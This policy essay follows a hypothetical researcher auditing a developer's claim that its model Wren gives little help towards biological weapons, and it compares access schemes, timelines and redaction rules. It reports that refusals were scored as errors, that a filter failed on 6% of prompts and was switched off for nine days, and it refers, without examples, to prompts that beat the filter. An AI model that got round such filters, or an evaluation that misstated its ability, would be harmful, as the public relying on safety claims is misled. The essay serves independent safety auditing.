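Karin Holt, a microbiologist at a Danish university, doubts the main claim in Larkfield's risk report, that Wren gives a novice little help towards a biological weapon. Larkfield bases the claim on two arguments, that Wren lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that a filter blocks most requests about the rest. Holt wants to check both arguments with two colleagues, a statistician and a computer scientist.

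She first has to find out what kind of help "little help" refers to. Anthropic's policy, for example, has one threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, and another for models that could "functionally substitute" for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

The threshold for new weapons also used to include the words "significantly help". According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant help to the relevant groups but do not meet the reworded threshold. Someone who asked only whether the models had met the current threshold would get an accurate "no" without learning that the wording had changed or that the models may give significant help. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so Holt should ask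 Larkfield for the old definitions as well as the current one.

She also needs more than a public report normally contains. The public version of Anthropic's August report has about seven pages on new chemical and biological weapons, and only about three of those describe how people use the models and what the models can do.

Holt's request then has to satisfy the five questions of the Five Safes.

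The project is easy to justify because the public has an obvious interest in whether the claim is true. Approval should cover Holt's question rather than a fixed list of pages, and she should be given an index of the records. Otherwise she will have to apply again whenever a document refers to another that isn't on the list, as British researchers do when they guess wrong about which variables they need.

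Deciding whom to admit is more difficult. Holt knows enough biology to tell whether one of Wren's answers would really help a weapon-maker, so she also knows enough to misuse it. A reader who knew no biology would be safer to admit but could not do the work. The scheme therefore has to check her background carefully and have a second qualified person read the most dangerous answers, so that nobody relies on her judgement alone. All three members of the team should also declare any ties to Larkfield or its competitors.

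The team could read most of the material through a monitored remote desktop, but should read Appendix B on Larkfield's premises. The US centers let researchers keep their phones, which is a tolerable risk when the screen shows large tables. But a single photograph could leak a short prompt, so phones should stay outside.

The level of detail matters most for the incident log, which contains users' chats. Holt does not need to read them all. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic reviewed contractors' chats from a period when its filters had not run on them, it had a model search all of the chats for harmful biology, and staff then read 92 transcripts. A program could search Larkfield's log in the same way and show the team only the few relevant chats.

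In the same incident, the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters also switched off the logging that should have sent those chats for review. Larkfield's log could likewise be blank for the days that matter, so Holt should also ask for the record of changes to the filter.

The outputs depend on why each passage is secret:

| Passage | Reason for secrecy | How the team reads it | What the team may publish |
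|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and test conditions | Little reason | Remote desktop | All of it |
| Wren's most dangerous answers | Could help a weapon-maker | Two readers, on the premises | How many were useful, and how the readers judged them |
| Prompts that beat the filter | Could help an attacker | Two readers, on the premises | The success rate, and the prompts after a repair |
| Training methods | Commercial | Remote desktop | Whether they affect the test scores |
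| Users' chats | Personal data | A program selects a few, without names | A summary |
| The nine days without a filter | Embarrassment | Remote desktop | All of it except the customer's name |
| The outside auditor's disagreement | Mostly embarrassment | Remote desktop | The disagreement and the auditor's reasons |

### What the team finds

Larkfield's public report says that Wren got 30% of its 1,200 laboratory questions right, and takes this as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The transcripts show that Wren often refused to answer, and that Larkfield counted every refusal as a mistake:

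- Right answers: 360
- Wrong answers: 360
- Refusals: 480
- Score that Larkfield reported: 360 ÷ 1,200 = 30%
- Score on the questions Wren answered: 360 ÷ 720 = 50%

Somebody who got Wren to stop refusing might therefore get correct answers about half the time. The figure could be lower or higher, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. But the argument that Wren lacks the knowledge is weaker than it looked, and the safety case now depends more on the filter. The filter failed on 6% of the testers' prompts, mostly those in one language, and was off for one customer for nine days in March.

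### How long the team would wait

The next table shows estimates of how long Holt's team would take to publish if Larkfield's documents fell under each of three designs, assuming four weeks of reading. The statistical column uses the average decision time in 2025 for data from one agency. The upper figure for the DSA assumes the company uses every chance to object. The embedded column uses the week between the end of METR's work at Anthropic and its first publication.

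| Step | Statistical design | DSA design | Embedded design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision on the application | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | No application; the developer invites |
| Background check | 13–17 weeks | Part of the decision | Unknown |
| Objections by the company | None | 0–17 weeks | None |
| Reading | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Check before publication | 6 weeks | None required | 1 week |
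| Total | 31–35 weeks | 20–37 weeks | 5 weeks after admission |
| New models in that time | About 5 | 3 to 6 | 0 or 1 |

The last row assumes one new model every six weeks, which is roughly Anthropic's recent pace. Its February report covered Claude Opus 4.6. By 22 September, when METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5, Anthropic had also deployed Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, making five new models in about seven months. This count excludes a model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic disclosed but did not release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

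The DSA total is also optimistic, since regulators had apparently approved no request for non-public data by mid-September 2026. The embedded total is optimistic because Holt can't apply to be an embedded evaluator, so she might never get access that way.

The slower designs are adequate for checking how a developer reasons, but too slow for checking whether its current model is safe. If Larkfield counts refusals as mistakes for Wren, it probably does the same for the next model, so a finding about its method will still apply a year later. The 6% failure rate, however, could be out of date as soon as Larkfield changes the filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks", and want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. Mowshowitz complained that even the month between the August report's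 cut-off date and its publication now seems like quite a while.

### What the team could publish

The designs differ at least as much in what they would let Holt tell the public:

| Finding | Statistical design | DSA design | Embedded design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren scored 50% on the questions it answered | Yes, but without naming Larkfield | Yes | Yes, unless Larkfield cuts the figure |
| The filter failed on 6% of prompts, mostly in one language | The 6% only | The 6%, and the rest if the regulator's terms allow | Probably the 6% only |
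| The filter was off for nine days for one customer | No | Yes, unless the regulator's terms forbid it | Only if Larkfield agrees |

The statistical rules would protect Larkfield more than is good for its users. They treat even a firm's presence in the data as confidential, so Holt could report only that an unnamed developer had miscounted refusals. That would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust Wren.

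The DSA would let her publish the most, because the company would have no right to approve her findings. But it would apply only if Wren were part of a service the Commission had designated, and journal reviewers could not see the transcripts behind her figures.

Under terms like those METR had in November, she could say that Larkfield's claim is weaker than its report suggests, and she could add a redaction statement if Larkfield removed the 50% and nine-day figures. Her findings would reach readers about six months sooner than under the statistical design, but only if Larkfield had invited her.

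### What a better scheme would include

An independent referee for redactions would improve all three designs. The developer would give a reason for each proposed cut, and the referee would read the full draft and accept, narrow or reject each one. The referee would also check whether the cuts together slant the draft in one direction.

The DSA's delegated act already requires a regulator's expert advisers to be independent of both sides. If a company does not supply information in time, the regulator must still decide by the deadline using the information it has, so the company can't benefit from stalling. A levy on all developers could pay the referee. Anthropic accepts that using pooled or government money would be better than paying its own evaluator.

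The best argument against a referee is that she might wrongly release a method for defeating safeguards, which nobody could then recall, whereas a passage can be restored later if she wrongly upholds a cut. This is convincing for information that could help an attacker, so such passages should stay secret while the developer appeals. For trade secrets, the developer should have to show a specific harm, and embarrassment should never count as one.

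Cotra's case for openness raises a different problem, because a referee's ruling would be one more verdict that outside scientists have to take on trust. Cotra also points out that developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. A cut made to slow a competitor can therefore also keep it from making its own models safer. The referee should weigh this when a developer claims commercial harm, but she will sometimes still uphold the cut.

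For that reason a second team should have the right to read the same records and test the first team's conclusions. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking each year, going from three readers to six raises the total yearly risk from about 3% to about 6%. That increase seems acceptable if it lets us find out whether Holt has misread the transcripts, though perhaps not for the handful of answers that would help someone build a weapon. For those, two readers from different teams might be enough.

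Vetting researchers before they have a particular request would save the most time. If Holt already had clearance, a decision might take two weeks, the reading four and the referee two. Eight weeks is still longer than the gap between Anthropic's model releases, but it is about a quarter of the wait under the statistical design. But a standing list tends to become a closed group, which was one of the complaints about Meta's academics, so newcomers need a way to get clearance without knowing somebody on the list. Clearance should also expire, because people's circumstances change after they pass a check.

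Somebody other than Larkfield should hold the logs of what researchers open, so that Larkfield can't work out which of its decisions they suspect. Moving the documents to a neutral site would give researchers more privacy, but it would also give thieves a second place to attack, and METR's near misses show that even a specialist organisation can leave security gaps. Keeping the documents on Larkfield's computers and sending the logs to a regulator would avoid most of that risk. Researchers would have to trust Larkfield not to keep a copy of the logs, but an inspector could check whether it had.

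Redactions should also have an end date, when the developer must either publish the passage or justify keeping it secret. A developer could fairly reply that a prompt it has blocked may still work on another company's model. The referee could then extend the redaction until the other developers have had time to test their own filters.

None of this will happen reliably unless a law requires it, because a developer that dislikes the referee can stop inviting researchers. But if a law lets outsiders read Larkfield's incident log, its staff will have a reason to write less in it, and the next nine days without a filter may go unrecorded. The law would therefore have to specify which records a developer must keep as well as who may read them.
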